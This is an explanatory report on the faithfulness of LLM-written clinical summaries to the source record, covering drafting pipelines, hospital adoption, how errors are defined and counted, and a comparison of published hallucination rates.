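# Faithfulness of AI-written clinical summaries to the patient record, and how it is overseen

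## Clinical summaries and how AI systems write them

A clinical summary is a short account of a patient's illness and care, condensed from longer documents so that a clinician or the patient can act without reading them all. Doctors and nurses have always written such summaries themselves, but many hospitals now use a large language model (LLM), a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next, to write the first draft. A clinician reads the draft, sometimes corrects it, and decides on treatment partly based on it. Treatment can therefore depend on the summary's faithfulness, meaning its agreement with the source record (the specific notes, results, letters or transcript it was drawn from).

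### The record and its summaries

Most of this source material sits in the electronic health record (EHR), the digital version of a patient's medical records. According to *Improving Large Language Models' Summarization Accuracy by Adding Highlights to Discharge Notes*, the EHR was originally meant for communication among health professionals, though US rules now also require that patients can see their notes through an online portal. Part of the record is structured, with laboratory values, medication orders and vital signs in fixed fields that a computer can sort. About 80% of the record is free text, according to *Real-World Implementation of Large Language Models for Writing Clinical Discharge Summaries*, a study at a network of five National Health Service hospitals in London. Clinicians search through this text by hand whenever they write up a hospital stay.

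A discharge summary tells the patient and the next clinicians what happened during a hospital stay and what must follow. It covers diagnoses, test results, treatment and follow-up, and its main narrative section, the hospital course, recounts the stay. For example, a hospital team might stop a blood thinner because of a bleed and want it restarted in two weeks if the blood count has recovered. The family doctor may learn this only from the discharge summary, and will rely on it to decide whether to restart the drug. *Assessing the quality of AI-generated and physician-written discharge summaries*, from a Dutch academic hospital, cites earlier research that links better discharge letters with fewer complications afterwards, and late or inadequate ones with medication errors and avoidable readmissions. Doctors short of time often leave these documents incomplete, so the human-written versions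 that AI drafts replace also have faults.

A chart summary condenses earlier notes for a clinician who is about to see the patient. The clinician uses it to decide what to ask, what to examine and which old results to follow up. Epic, the largest US supplier of EHR software, says in Becker's Hospital Review's *How Epic incorporates AI into charting* that such summaries cover the patient's care since the clinician last saw them, including care at other organizations. The summaries are meant to reduce information overload, which Verma, Alsentzer and colleagues (2025) blame for mental strain on clinicians and delays in care in *Verifiable Summarization of Electronic Health Records Using Large Language Models*.

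Emergency physicians routinely summarize a patient's history and presentation in a single sentence, the "one-liner". *Large language model-generated clinical summaries in emergency departments* (Golchini, Mehandru and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a support for rapid decisions. At the change of shift, the outgoing nurse gives the incoming nurse a similar summary of what happened and what to watch.

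A visit note documents one consultation. Its readers include the same clinician months later, colleagues, the staff who assign billing codes, and the patient. Once a clinician signs the note, it joins the EHR, and the next chart summary may draw on it. Any mistake left in the note can therefore become part of the source record for that summary.

### From the record to a signed summary

*Adoption and Use of LLMs at an Academic Medical Center* (Shah, Ambers and colleagues, 2026) describes in detail the drafting steps for ChatEHR, a system that Stanford Medicine built into its own EHR. Commercial tools may differ in specifics, but they have to solve the same problems.

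The first is selecting the records to summarize. A Stanford clinician using ChatEHR chooses a time range and the types of data to include from a menu of notes, medication orders, diagnostic reports, laboratory results, procedure notes, other orders and records from outside organizations. About a third of sessions use every type, and more than half include outside records. When the task is always the same, the developers fix the selection in advance. For a pilot in an ear, nose and throat clinic, they chose one year of notes and had the model summarize symptoms, medications, imaging results and the reason for referral for 29 patients before their visits. For a nursing pilot, they chose the medications, measurements and charted observations from a single shift. Information outside the selection can appear in the summary only by chance or if the model invents it.

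The selected material must then fit the model's context window, the maximum amount of text that the model can process at one time. This is measured in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. 120,000 tokens are roughly 90,000 words of English prose, or fewer where the data are full of codes and numbers. Only about 35% of ChatEHR queries involved fewer than 120,000 tokens, and Stanford's longest patient timelines reach 20 million. The software counts the tokens and picks a model accordingly. If the record is still too long, it splits the material into chunks, sends them to the model in parallel and combines the answers. This makes very long records usable, but no single pass covers everything. If one chunk shows that a drug was started and another shows that it was stopped, the software has to put the two together correctly when it combines the answers.

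Another way to shrink the input is the extract-then-abstract approach, which Verma and colleagues used for patients admitted with heart failure. Their system extracts relevant information from the notes, following a list of what a heart failure summary should contain, and then writes a summary from the extracts. The list builds clinical judgment about relevance into the design, where physicians can inspect it, but the summary's usefulness depends on how well the list suits the patient.

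The model receives the record and a prompt, which is the written instructions for the task. One part of the prompt, called the system prompt, is the same for every user. Stanford's system prompt restricts the model to the notes of the one patient in its context and forbids it to make up information or fill gaps with assumptions or general medical knowledge. If the answer is missing, the model must explain that the data may not include it or that it may fall outside the chosen time range. The model must also keep medical terms and abbreviations as they appear in the notes. The clinician adds a request to the system prompt, which can be as brief as an instruction to summarize the patient's medical history.

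Stanford chose this wording from three candidates. The team used each version to ask five questions about each of ten patient records. A physician scored the 150 responses, giving one point for accurate and complete answers, half a point for incomplete answers or those of limited use, and nothing for wrong or unhelpful ones. The test was sensible but small, and its questions covered diagnostic reasoning, the interpretation of findings and management plans, but not summaries, which turned out to be the most frequent task. The London team used a more structured approach for discharge summaries, with template prompts for two sections, the clinical summary and the plan with its requested actions. They developed the templates on 43 hospital stays and kept 9 for testing.

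These choices can greatly affect how usable the summaries are. Reviewers found two-thirds of the summaries usable in the ear, nose and throat pilot, but only one-eighth in the nursing pilot. Shah and colleagues concluded that both the prompt and the choice of data for the nursing pilot needed substantial rework.

The model then writes the draft, token by token. Most ChatEHR responses arrive within 20 seconds, and for complex patients, assembling the record accounts for nearly all of the wait. The average query costs 16 cents. An instruction to use only facts from the notes makes a faithful draft more likely but doesn't guarantee one. In this basic procedure, no separate step compares each finished sentence with the record before the clinician sees it.

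For a discharge summary or visit note, the clinician who reads, edits and signs the draft is responsible for that comparison. The signature makes the draft part of the record and carries professional duties. A chart summary can skip this stage. The clinician reads it on a screen, perhaps a minute before the patient comes in, and may have nothing to sign. Stanford asks users to watch a training video that stresses verifying outputs before relying on them for decisions. Such preparation seems to be uncommon. *AI Insights from the Arch Collaborative 2026* (Anderson, Beyer and Blauer, 2026), a report by the health-technology research firm KLAS, covers clinicians at 12 organizations with Epic software. Fewer than 25% of those who had adopted AI tools felt adequately trained to use AI-generated content in their work. All 12 organizations had above-average satisfaction with their EHR, so the figure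 could well be lower elsewhere.

### Notes from a recorded consultation

An ambient scribe records the conversation between clinician and patient. Speech recognition turns the recording into a transcript, and an LLM uses the transcript to draft a visit note for the clinician to edit and sign. Epic released its own version, AI Charting, in February 2026. It also prepares orders based on what the clinician and patient said.

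AI scribes and tools that summarize documents do similar writing tasks. In both cases, an LLM condenses a text into a shorter one that is supposed to contain nothing else, and a reviewer can check each statement against the source. This report therefore considers the evidence on both together. Scribes are also the more common tool in US hospitals, and studies of them can show how clinicians treat AI drafts in ordinary work.

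Error rates measured for AI scribes do not easily carry over to chart summaries, or the reverse. A transcript covers one conversation and normally fits whole in a model's context window, whereas a chart may hold years of overlapping and partly outdated notes, so a person or a system has to choose among them. Scribes, however, depend on speech recognition, which document summaries do not. If the software gets a drug name wrong, the note can match the transcript exactly and still misreport the visit. A clinician checking a scribe's draft was in the room and can compare it with memory, but one reading a chart summary may never have seen the underlying notes, and the tool's main appeal is that reading them should be unnecessary.

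AI scribes and tools that read the patient's chart are converging. Heymann (2026), of the market-intelligence firm Galen Growth, distinguishes scribes, which turn live audio into a note, from tools that answer questions about the stored chart, such as the read-only connection to Epic that OpenAI launched on September 1, 2026. But scribe companies now offer chart tools too. Abridge (2026), one of the largest, reports that since April more than 300 health systems have adopted its decision-support tool, which connects to the patient's chart. A note from such a system may draw on both a transcript and a chart, so anyone checking it needs both.

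### How widely hospitals use these tools

The best national figures come from the American Hospital Association's annual survey of US hospitals. *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals* (Everson, Nong and Richwine, 2025) analyzed 2,174 responses from April to September 2024. It found that 31.5% of hospitals used generative AI (AI that produces new text or images) within their EHR, and that another 24.7% planned to do so within a year. In the 2025 survey, which ran from April to October, 77% of hospitals used generative AI, according to *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* (Richwine, Everson and Nong, 2026).

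They describe this as more than double the 2024 rate, which somewhat overstates the growth because the 2025 questionnaire also covered tools outside the EHR, while the 2024 figure excluded them. For tools within the EHR, the share rose from 31.5% to 61%, just short of doubling in a year but still well above the about 56% expected from hospitals' plans.

Hospitals use AI more often to document consultations, through ambient scribes, than to write other kinds of summaries. In 2025, 73% used it for this purpose, while 34% used it to generate discharge summaries for patients, 33% to summarize charts for nursing handoff and 26% to summarize charts when a patient arrived from another care setting. The 34% figure is hard to interpret because "discharge summaries for patients" could mean the clinical document or a plain-language version for the patient to take home. The questionnaire had no item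 for the summary that a doctor reads before an office visit. A hospital also counted as a user whether one clinic or every ward had the tool.

Adoption varies by type of hospital and, most of all, by software. In 2024, 48.8% of hospitals with Epic's record software used generative AI within it, compared with 15.6% of those with software from its competitor Oracle. The share was 38.5% among hospitals in a larger system and 16.3% among independent ones. Epic holds 43.7% of the American acute care market, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic expands AI ambitions with agent platform, Cosmos-powered predictions and workflow automation* (2026), so its own figures are informative about the American market as a whole. In February 2026, Epic said its chart summary feature was used over 16 million times a month, nearly three times as often as in November 2025. By August, Fierce Healthcare reported,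 more than 300 health systems were using Epic's summaries for clinicians and nurses.

Counts like these show that a feature is available and that people open it, but they don't show that people rely on it routinely. At Stanford, about 7,000 physicians and other practitioners had access to ChatEHR's chat window from September 2025. In the first three months or so, 1,075 people completed the training and became users, and roughly 100 used it on a given day. About 30% of their queries asked for a summary. Anderson and colleagues found that physicians were more inclined to use AI for visit notes and patient histories, and nurses for summaries of a shift or a stay.

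The same product can also succeed in one part of a hospital system and fail in another. *Epic UGM FOMO generator SF03 tale of 2 environments* (Lin, 2026), a physician's notes from Epic's annual conference, describes a pilot of chart summaries at Hartford. Hospital teams were delighted with the drafts of the hospital course, but use in the outpatient clinics dropped quickly. This was partly because the tool worked mainly from notes and missed some information elsewhere in the record, and partly because the summaries were long. One, for a patient with 21 listed problems, was too long to save the doctor much effort. Hartford set the outpatient version aside for later review, and Epic is planning major additions to it.

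## What it means for a summary to be faithful to its source

A summary is faithful if its source record supports every statement in it. This is a narrower property than usefulness to doctors, which was the main question in the Hartford pilot. In principle, anyone can check it by comparing the two documents, without meeting the patient. *Hallucination Detection-Guided Preference Optimization for Clinical Summarization* (Seethakantha, Thai and colleagues, 2026) uses a definition of this kind and gives the example of a summary that reports a negative leg ultrasound when the notes mention no such scan. Even if the patient did have a negative scan, the statement is unfaithful because nothing in the notes supports it.

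Whether a summary is faithful to its source is a separate question from whether it is true. Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020), in *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, drew this distinction for summaries of BBC news articles. One of their models correctly dated a London mayoral election to 2016, but the date was unfaithful because the article gave no year. Conversely, a clinical summary that copies a wrong allergy from the chart is faithful but inaccurate. Medical writers often call both unfaithfulness and inaccuracy "hallucination". *Addressing benchmarking gaps in large language models for health and medicine* describes the word as an umbrella term, and lists false medical claims separately from distortion or fabrication of the context a model was given. Only the second category concerns faithfulness.

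A faithful summary can still leave out important information, or run so long that nobody reads it. *Developing and Evaluating Large Language Model–Generated Emergency Medicine Handoff Notes* therefore scored such qualities separately, on a scale of 1 to 5. The AI-written notes averaged 4.52 for correctness, 4.00 for completeness and 4.04 for usefulness, and a single overall grade would have hidden these differences.

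### Claims and two measures

To measure faithfulness, a checker first splits the summary into claims, the smallest statements that can be checked separately. For example, "Severe anemia caused by a stomach ulcer" contains two claims, one about the anemia's severity and one about its cause. The checker then compares each claim with the source record and labels it supported, contradicted or not addressed. Computer scientists call these labels entailment, contradiction and neutral. *DocLens* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) merges contradiction and neutral, which is enough for a pass-or-fail check. Keeping them separate helps the clinician who repairs the draft, because the record contains the right answer to a contradicted claim, but the clinician can only delete or investigate a claim the record does not address.

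Two fractions summarize the result:

- Supported share = supported claims ÷ all claims in the summary
- Coverage = relevant source facts that appear in the summary ÷ all relevant source facts

Take an invented record with ten relevant facts, from which an AI system has written a summary of nine claims.

| Source record | Summary | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Admitted with pneumonia | Admitted with pneumonia | Supported |
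| Ceftriaxone (an antibiotic) for five days | Ceftriaxone for five days | Supported |
| Fever gone by day three | Fever gone by day three | Supported |
| Mild anemia | Severe anemia | Contradicted |
| No cause of anemia given | Stomach ulcer caused the anemia | Not addressed |
| Scan showed a nodule in the left lung | Scan showed a nodule in the left lung | Supported |
| Biopsy of the nodule taken | Absent | Omitted |
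| Biopsy result pending | Absent | Omitted |
| Takes metformin for diabetes | Takes metformin for diabetes | Supported |
| Stopped smoking in 2010 | Stopped smoking in 2010 | Supported |
| Family doctor to repeat blood count in two weeks | Family doctor to repeat blood count in two weeks | Supported |

Seven of the nine claims are supported, so the supported share is 78%. Seven of the ten facts appear correctly, so coverage is 70%. The mild anemia does not count as covered here, because the reader would be misled about its severity. A lenient checker might count it because the summary mentions anemia, which would raise coverage to 80%.

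The way the checker splits claims also changes the percentages. If the checker splits "severe anemia" into two claims, that she had anemia (supported) and that it was severe (contradicted), the supported share rises to 8 out of 10, or 80%, even though the summary is the same. Splitting the matching fact in the record puts coverage at 8 out of 11, or 73%. Percentages from two studies are therefore comparable only if both split claims in much the same way.

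Neither fraction accounts for how much an error matters. Omitting the biopsy doesn't affect the supported share, and it lowers coverage no more than omitting two trivial facts would. Yet if the nodule is cancer, the family doctor may not know there is a result to look for. Each measure is also easy to satisfy alone. A summary consisting only of "admitted with pneumonia" would have a supported share of 100% and coverage of 10%. Pasting in the whole record would score 100% on both, but the doctor would have just as much to read.

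Coverage is also hard to measure because someone must decide which facts are relevant. Researchers often use a human-written summary as the standard. Xie and colleagues calculate "claim recall" as the share of claims in a human-written reference that the AI text supports, and "claim precision" as the share of the AI text's claims that the reference supports. A claim that is well grounded in the source still lowers precision if the human writer left it out, so they treat precision as a measure of conciseness. They test agreement with the source separately by checking the passages that the AI system cites for each statement.

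*Optimizing Long-Form Clinical Text Generation with Claim-Based Rewards* (2025) compares an AI note's claims with the recorded dialogue, which gives the supported share as defined above. Its recall score still depends on a list of reference claims, so if the person who wrote the reference forgot the biopsy, an AI summary's recall score does not fall when it also omits the biopsy. The paper trains a model using the harmonic mean of the two scores as a reward, an average that stays low if either score is low. The invented summary would get 74%. A single score is convenient for training, but a hospital that saw only the 74% could not tell whether its software tends to invent things or to leave them out. Other software, such as the system presented in *VeriFact* (Chung, Swaminathan and colleagues, 2025), automatically checks claims against the patient's record.

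### Types of error

Maynez and colleagues divided errors into intrinsic errors, which misuse information in the source, and extrinsic errors, which add information that is not in it. In the example, "severe" is an intrinsic error and the stomach ulcer is an extrinsic one. Intrinsic errors correspond closely to altered statements, which change something in the record, and extrinsic errors to unsupported statements, which have no basis in it.

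Some intrinsic errors do not contradict the source. *Adapted Large Language Models Can Outperform Medical Experts in Clinical Text Summarization* (2023) describes a medical expert who condensed a patient's "diabetes and neuropathy" (nerve damage) into "diabetic neuropathy". Both conditions were in the source. The expert added a causal link between them, which is medically common but which the source neither confirmed nor ruled out.

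In *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*, Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025) argue that clinical work needs finer categories of error. The team, from the note-drafting company Tortus AI, uses four. A fabrication is information with no evidence in the source. A negation denies a clinically relevant fact, as when a note lists "no chest pain" for a patient who reported it. A causality error adds a cause that the source does not explicitly give. A contextual error mixes unrelated topics from the source, for instance by attaching one drug's side effects to another.

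Doctors applied these categories to 191 faulty sentences in notes that GPT-4 had drafted from primary care consultations. They classed 43% as fabrications, 30% as negations, 17% as contextual and 10% as causal. Asgari and colleagues were most concerned about the negations, which appeared mostly in the plan section. A later reader who finds both a statement and its opposite may be unable to tell which is right.

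The changed severity in the invented summary does not clearly fit any of the four categories. *MedVAL* (2025) has categories for statements that exaggerate or understate urgency, severity or confidence. *MIMIC-Note-Extract* (2026) uses a broader category, "clinically altered meaning", for text that stays close to the source but that a clinician would interpret differently.

Overstated confidence should be its own category of error because AI drafts can present possibilities as findings. *AgenticSum* (Piya and Beheshti, 2026) includes the record of a patient whose headaches had begun 10 days earlier. A scan suggested a possible benign tumor, and the pathology result was pending. The AI summary reported the pending result as a benign tumor, so a doctor who believed it would have no reason to check for the actual result. The summary also described the patient as a 10-year-old male, an age that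 may have come from the 10 days, and reported cancer spread to a lymph node, which the record never mentions.

The type of error can also affect which remedy works. Seethakantha and colleagues trained a small open model, Llama-3.1-8B, to prefer summaries that had been corrected with the help of an automatic error detector. Clinicians counted 29 errors in its summaries before this training and 15 after. Unsupported statements fell from 21 to 7, while contradicted facts stayed at 8. These are small counts from one model, but they show how a single total can hide a type of error that did not improve.

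### Abbreviations, conflicts and old lists

Real records are messier than the invented one. Piya and Beheshti mention copied sections, fragmented timelines and shorthand used at only one institution, which make it harder to tell whether a record supports a claim.

Abbreviations are the simplest case. "MS" can mean multiple sclerosis, mitral stenosis (a narrowed heart valve) or morphine sulfate. "Multiple sclerosis" is a fair paraphrase if the same note mentions a neurologist and brain lesions. If the letters stand alone in a list, any expansion is a guess and should count as unsupported, even if it later proves correct. Stanford's instruction to keep abbreviations as written in the notes avoids the guess but leaves the reader to work out the meaning.

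Two notes can also contradict each other. Suppose a nurse records that a patient smokes daily and a surgeon records that she has never smoked. The record then both supports and contradicts each claim, so a checker that stops at the first supporting passage will approve whichever claim the summary contains. A faithful summary reports the disagreement, with the author and date of each note. If a later note explicitly corrects an earlier one, the summary should give the corrected version.

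A stale medication list can conflict with a later record. Suppose a March list includes warfarin, a blood thinner, and another hospital stops the drug in a June letter. A July summary that says "takes warfarin" matches the March list but is unfaithful, because it is a claim about the present and the June letter contradicts it. "Warfarin was on the March list" would be faithful. Now suppose the clinician excluded outside records when selecting notes for the summary. The model never receives the June letter, so "takes warfarin" agrees with everything it was given. The mistake is in the selection, and checking the summary against the same notes cannot find it.

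### The dispute over inference

The hardest case is a reasonable conclusion that is not written in the record. A patient has burning pain in the upper stomach after meals and has taken ibuprofen almost daily for six months. The doctor stops the ibuprofen, prescribes a drug to protect the stomach and orders a test for bacteria that cause ulcers, but never names a diagnosis. Researchers disagree about whether an AI-drafted note may list peptic ulcer disease.

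Under the strict view, a summary may not state what the source only implies. Piya and Beheshti instruct their LLM judge to accept a statement only if the source makes it explicitly and unambiguously, and to reject anything that requires inference, clinical reasoning or medical knowledge. They worry that a model fills gaps with whatever was typical in its training data, and that the result is plausible enough to mislead. A strict rule also lets a reviewer settle most disputes by looking for the passage in the source.

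The stomach case comes from *Beyond Literal Summarization* (2026), an April proposal from the research group at the company Augnito. It takes the opposite view, arguing that a visit note is an act of interpretation. It reasons that doctors turn lay language into medical terms and symptoms into working diagnoses, so a rule that penalizes inference will push developers toward notes that are technically faithful but clinically incomplete. The proposal sorts claims into tiers. It accepts direct statements, paraphrases, equivalent drug names and reasonable clinical inferences, and rejects contradictions and speculation with no basis in the conversation. A specific drug, dose, frequency or duration with no equivalent in the transcript always fails.

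The Augnito group tested this on AI-written notes from 100 consultations. An LLM judge with strict instructions flagged an average of 35.2% of claims as hallucinated. A judge that had the new instructions and could look up medical terms in a knowledge base flagged 9.1%, and human annotators flagged 10.4%. So the definition and judge changed the apparent error rate almost fourfold on the same notes. *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM* reports that published hallucination rates for medical summaries range from 1.47% to 61.6%, and different definitions probably explain some of that range.

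The experiment is weaker evidence for permitting inference than it first appears. Many of the strict judge's flags were unrelated to clinical reasoning. It rejected "emesis" because the patient had said "vomiting", and lisinopril because the transcript used the brand name Zestril. It also did not check other sections of the note for support. A strict rule could avoid these errors and still exclude unstated diagnoses. Maynez and colleagues, for instance, did not count paraphrases as hallucinations. The second judge differed in all these ways at once, so the fall from 35.2% to 9.1% does not show how much permitting inference contributed. Similar averages also do not show that the judge and the annotators flagged the same claims.

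The paper's sample note shows how permission to infer can let in details the transcript doesn't support. It gives the patient's age as 54, which is nowhere in the transcript. It also gives a "15 pack-year" smoking history, a figure that multiplies packs per day by years. The patient had said only that he smoked for about fifteen years, so the figure assumes a pack a day. Neither claim appears in the paper's table of judged examples. The table does include "alert, in no acute distress", which the lenient judge accepted as a standard phrase for a patient with normal vital signs, although the transcript contains no vital signs. The judge also accepted a plan to consider specialist referral on the grounds that guidelines recommend it, although the doctor had not proposed one.

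Evidence from emergency medicine gives reasons both for and against including diagnoses that a record supports but doesn't state. *EarlyDx* (2026) found that 57% of the diagnoses supported by patients' records were not stated in them. It counted a diagnosis as stated only if its full title, or every content word of that title, appeared in the text, so some of the 57% may have been stated in other words. Even so, a summary limited to stated diagnoses would miss many that the record supports. But models not trained for the task did much worse on unstated diagnoses than on stated ones. They recovered 37–65% of the stated diagnoses, while general-purpose models recovered 9–31% of the unstated ones and medical models 3–6%.

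Research on ordinary summarization has also not settled whether a summary may add accurate information from outside its source. *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (2022) notes that such information could improve a summary. Maynez and colleagues also favored allowing accurate background knowledge, but over 90% of the additions from outside the source in their test were wrong. Those models were far weaker than current ones, so the figure is a poor guide to today's error rate. It does show that accepting accurate additions requires a way to identify them, which the source document alone cannot provide.

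Much of the disagreement goes away if the summary labels its inferences. In *AI hallucinations in medicine are more than made-up facts*, the physician Bahamonde (2026) wants notes to separate what was observed, inferred and verified, and points out that unverified does not mean false. "Symptoms suggest peptic ulcer disease; no diagnosis recorded" tells the reader about the possible diagnosis without attributing it to the doctor. An unlabeled "peptic ulcer disease" should count as unsupported. The strict rule is the better default for chart summaries because their readers may never open the notes. For a visit note, the doctor who was in the room can adopt the inference by signing the note, provided the draft clearly marks it as an inference.

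### Errors inherited from the record

A summary that repeats a mistake in the record is faithful to it but still wrong, and comparing the two will not reveal the mistake. Catching it requires medical knowledge, another source or the patient. Ideally, a capable model would detect obvious nonsense by itself.

In a study published in *The Lancet Digital Health* in February 2026, researchers at Mount Sinai in New York tested whether AI models could identify false medical content. According to HealthManagement's *Accessing LLM Vulnerability to Medical Misinformation*, two physicians inserted one fabricated recommendation into each of a set of real discharge notes. Mount Sinai's *Can Medical AI Lie?* quotes one that advised a patient with bleeding from an inflamed esophagus to drink cold milk. The researchers also used 140 health myths from online forums and a set of short clinical scenarios that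 physicians had checked. They tested each model first with neutral wording and then with versions built around ten logical fallacies. Mount Sinai's announcement reports nine models and over a million prompts, while HealthManagement reports 20 models and more than 3.4 million.

Dennstädt reports in *Medical False Statements* that, with neutral wording, AI models accepted 46.1% of the false statements in discharge notes and 8.9% of those from social media. The overall acceptance rate was about 32%, according to Reuters' *Medical misinformation more likely to fool AI if source appears legitimate* (2026). The models were more likely to accept a false statement when a senior clinician endorsed it in the prompt.

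Eyal Klang, who co-led the study, concluded that how a claim is written affects these models more than whether it is correct. The prompts citing a senior clinician support this, because they changed the wording around a claim but not the claim itself. The contrast between discharge notes and social media is less convincing, because the two sets contained different false claims. Advice to avoid citrus before a blood test is harder to recognize as false than a forum post recommending rectal garlic. The models also accepted few of the false claims in the physician-checked scenarios, which suggests that clinical language alone does not explain the result.

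The averages include some very small models. Models with fewer than 10 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) accepted more than 45% of false claims on average, while those with more than 30 billion usually accepted less than 25%. GPT-4o, which is now well out of date, accepted 10.6%, and current models would probably do better.

The models' task was to find errors in the notes, not to summarize them. A model told to summarize faithfully should report the cold-milk advice, since it is in the note. The study therefore measures error detection, which a hospital might add to a summarizer as a safeguard, and suggests that many of the models tested would do it poorly. A model that misses a false statement when asked to look for one is unlikely to point it out unprompted while summarizing.

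When a statement in the record seems wrong, a better summary attributes it to its source ("the discharge note advises cold milk") and puts any doubt in a separate, visible comment. The attributed claim is faithful, and it is true even if the advice is wrong, because the note does contain that advice. If the summary repeats an error without attribution and a clinician signs it, the chart then has two documents that support the error. If the model silently corrects the statement instead, the correction may be wrong, and even when it is right, the clinician never learns that the chart needs fixing.

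## Unsupported and altered statements in AI summaries

Two prominent counts, both from 2025 papers, put the rate of unsupported statements in AI summaries at 1.47% and 42%. In both, clinicians checked the output of the June 2023 version of OpenAI's GPT-4. Much stronger models have replaced it, so neither figure is a good estimate of today's error rate. The two counts are still among the most detailed checks that clinicians have made by hand. Most of the difference between the two rates comes from how the researchers counted.

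### Notes from mock consultations

The 1.47% comes from Asgari and colleagues at Tortus AI, a scribe company. They ran 18 experiments with 25 transcripts each, mostly of mock primary care consultations from the public PriMock collection. In nearly all of them, GPT-4 wrote a note from each transcript, and the team varied the prompt or procedure between experiments. This gave 450 pairs of transcript and note.

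Two doctors from a group of 50 compared each note with its transcript. They marked a sentence in the note as a hallucination if the transcript contained no evidence for it, and a sentence in the transcript as omitted if it was clinically relevant but missing from the note. An error was "major" if, left uncorrected, it could change the patient's diagnosis or management. A senior clinician settled disagreements.

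Of 12,999 note sentences, 191 were unsupported, and 84 of those were major. The plan section had the most major ones. The team reports 21% for the plan, 10.5% for the assessment and 5.2% for symptoms. These are presumably percentages of all 191 unsupported sentences, which would put about 40 of the 84 major ones in the plan. The notes also omitted 1,712 (3.45%) of the 49,590 transcript sentences, and 286 of these omissions were major.

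Clinicians sign whole notes, so the counts are easier to interpret per note. The average note had 29 sentences and its transcript had 110. Dividing the errors by 450 notes gives about 0.42 unsupported sentences and 3.8 omitted sentences per note. The average note had more than three times as many major omissions (0.64) as major unsupported sentences (0.19), because omissions were so much more common. Asgari and colleagues conclude that unsupported sentences are more likely to lead to harm, since 44% of them were major compared with 17% of omissions, but this holds only for a single error picked at random, not for a whole note.

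The 1.47% is also an average over very different experiments. One experiment, in which GPT-4 first extracted a list of facts, produced 54 of the 191 unsupported sentences. Excluding that experiment lowers the average from 0.42 to 0.32 unsupported sentences per note. Another started from a deliberately bad note to test whether a revision step could repair it. A third scored notes that clinicians had written, and a fourth used transcripts from a different collection. No hospital would use a system that mixed these procedures, so the average doesn't describe any real product.

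All the authors worked for Tortus AI, and the first two experiments used the prompts already in its product. Doctors who volunteered through the company's platform did the initial marking for £5 a note, but the company's own senior clinicians reviewed every annotation. This is a reason for some caution about borderline cases, though the paper discloses the arrangement and reports its failed experiments as well as its successful ones.

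### Summaries of emergency visits

The 42% comes from *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries* (Williams, Bains and colleagues, 2025), which randomly sampled 100 adult visits to the emergency department of the University of California, San Francisco. For each visit, GPT-4 turned the emergency doctor's note, typically about 800 words long, into a discharge summary of about 235 words. Two emergency medicine residents independently checked each summary.

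Of the summaries, 42% contained unsupported statements and 47% omitted relevant information. In 10% there was an inaccuracy, meaning that the summary misstated something that the note recorded correctly. Only a third had no errors. GPT-3.5, the older model also tested, did worse on all three measures, with unsupported statements in 64% of its summaries, inaccuracies in 36% and omissions in 50%.

These are shares of summaries with at least one error, whereas the 1.47% is a share of sentences. Williams and colleagues also sorted the reviewers' comments by type. The entries add up to 48 unsupported statements, 10 inaccuracies and 64 omissions in the 100 summaries, which allows a comparison per document.

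| | Asgari and colleagues | Williams and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Published rate, unsupported | 1.47% of note sentences | 42% of summaries |
| Unsupported per document | 0.42 | 0.48 |
| Published rate, omitted | 3.45% of transcript sentences | 47% of summaries |
| Omissions per document | 3.8 | 0.64 |

So the same model added roughly one unsupported statement for every two documents in both studies, although the published rates differ by a factor of almost 30. The match is partly luck, since the sources, tasks and definitions all differed. In particular, the Tortus team's hallucinations include negations and mix-ups that Williams and colleagues might have classed as inaccuracies. Adding the 10 inaccuracies that Williams and colleagues found raises their rate from 0.48 to 0.58 per document. The remaining difference between the two studies' per-document rates is small enough for such details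 to explain it.

The comparison reverses for omissions, with the study that reported 3.45% counting about six times as many per document as the study that reported 47%. One reason is that the first study counted each omitted transcript sentence separately, while a single reviewer comment in the second could cover all of a patient's radiology results.

### Choosing a denominator

Other researchers have mixed up these numbers. *CARE* (2026), a proposal for a safety layer that flags likely errors in summaries, gives omission rates ranging "from 3–4% in controlled settings" to 47% in evaluations of whole encounters. A reader would assume that the controlled settings are safer. *Knowledge Graph-Augmented Ambient AI for Clinical Note Generation* (2026) attributes both the 1.47% and the 3.45% to a review of nearly 13,000 summary sentences, although the 3.45% is a share of the transcripts' 49,590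 sentences. Dividing the number of omitted sentences by the number of summary sentences would give 13%.

Both denominators are valid, but each affects how common the errors appear. The 49,590 transcript sentences include greetings, repetitions and questions that no note should contain, so the notes must have omitted more than 3.45% of the clinically relevant sentences. When errors are reported as a share of documents, a summary with one trivial addition counts the same as a summary with six dangerous ones.

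Error rates per sentence also don't account for the length of a note. *Knowledge Graph-Augmented Ambient AI for Clinical Note Generation* reports a comparison in which clinicians' notes averaged 19.1 claims and AI notes 36.9. At the same error rate per claim, the AI notes would contain nearly twice as many errors for the clinician to find. Even a low rate per sentence can affect many patients. If the 191 unsupported sentences had been distributed at random, about 35% of the 450 notes would have contained at least one. If each had been in a different note, the share would have been 42%, the highest possible.

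The number of errors per document, with major errors counted separately, is probably the best single measure for someone deciding whether to use a tool. Comparisons also require the same definition of an error. *Beyond Literal Summarization* showed that results from a strict and a lenient judge can differ almost fourfold on the same notes with the same denominator.

### Which unsupported statements count

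Of the 48 unsupported statements in the emergency summaries, the largest category, with 15, came from redactions. The university had removed identifying details from the notes before the study, and GPT-4 filled in some of the blanks, for instance by writing "headache" where the note had a redaction. A hospital using the original notes would not have these blanks.

Another 24 concerned what should happen after the visit. GPT-4 invented specialist follow-up (11 cases), advice on when to return to the emergency department (7), and follow-up with the family doctor or other instructions (6). Williams and colleagues point out that such advice was often appropriate for the patient. When they exclude the redaction errors and the invented follow-up and return advice, the share of error-free summaries rises from 33% to 47%.

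There is a better case for excluding errors caused by redactions than for excluding invented follow-up appointments. A family doctor who reads that a rheumatologist will see the patient has no reason to make a referral, even though no appointment exists. This is worse because a rheumatology visit would have been sensible. The redaction errors are still informative, since ordinary records also have missing details. In one of them, the most dangerous error in the study, GPT-4 filled a gap with a diagnosis of vertigo, probably from a stroke, for a patient who had a migraine.

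### Evidence on newer systems

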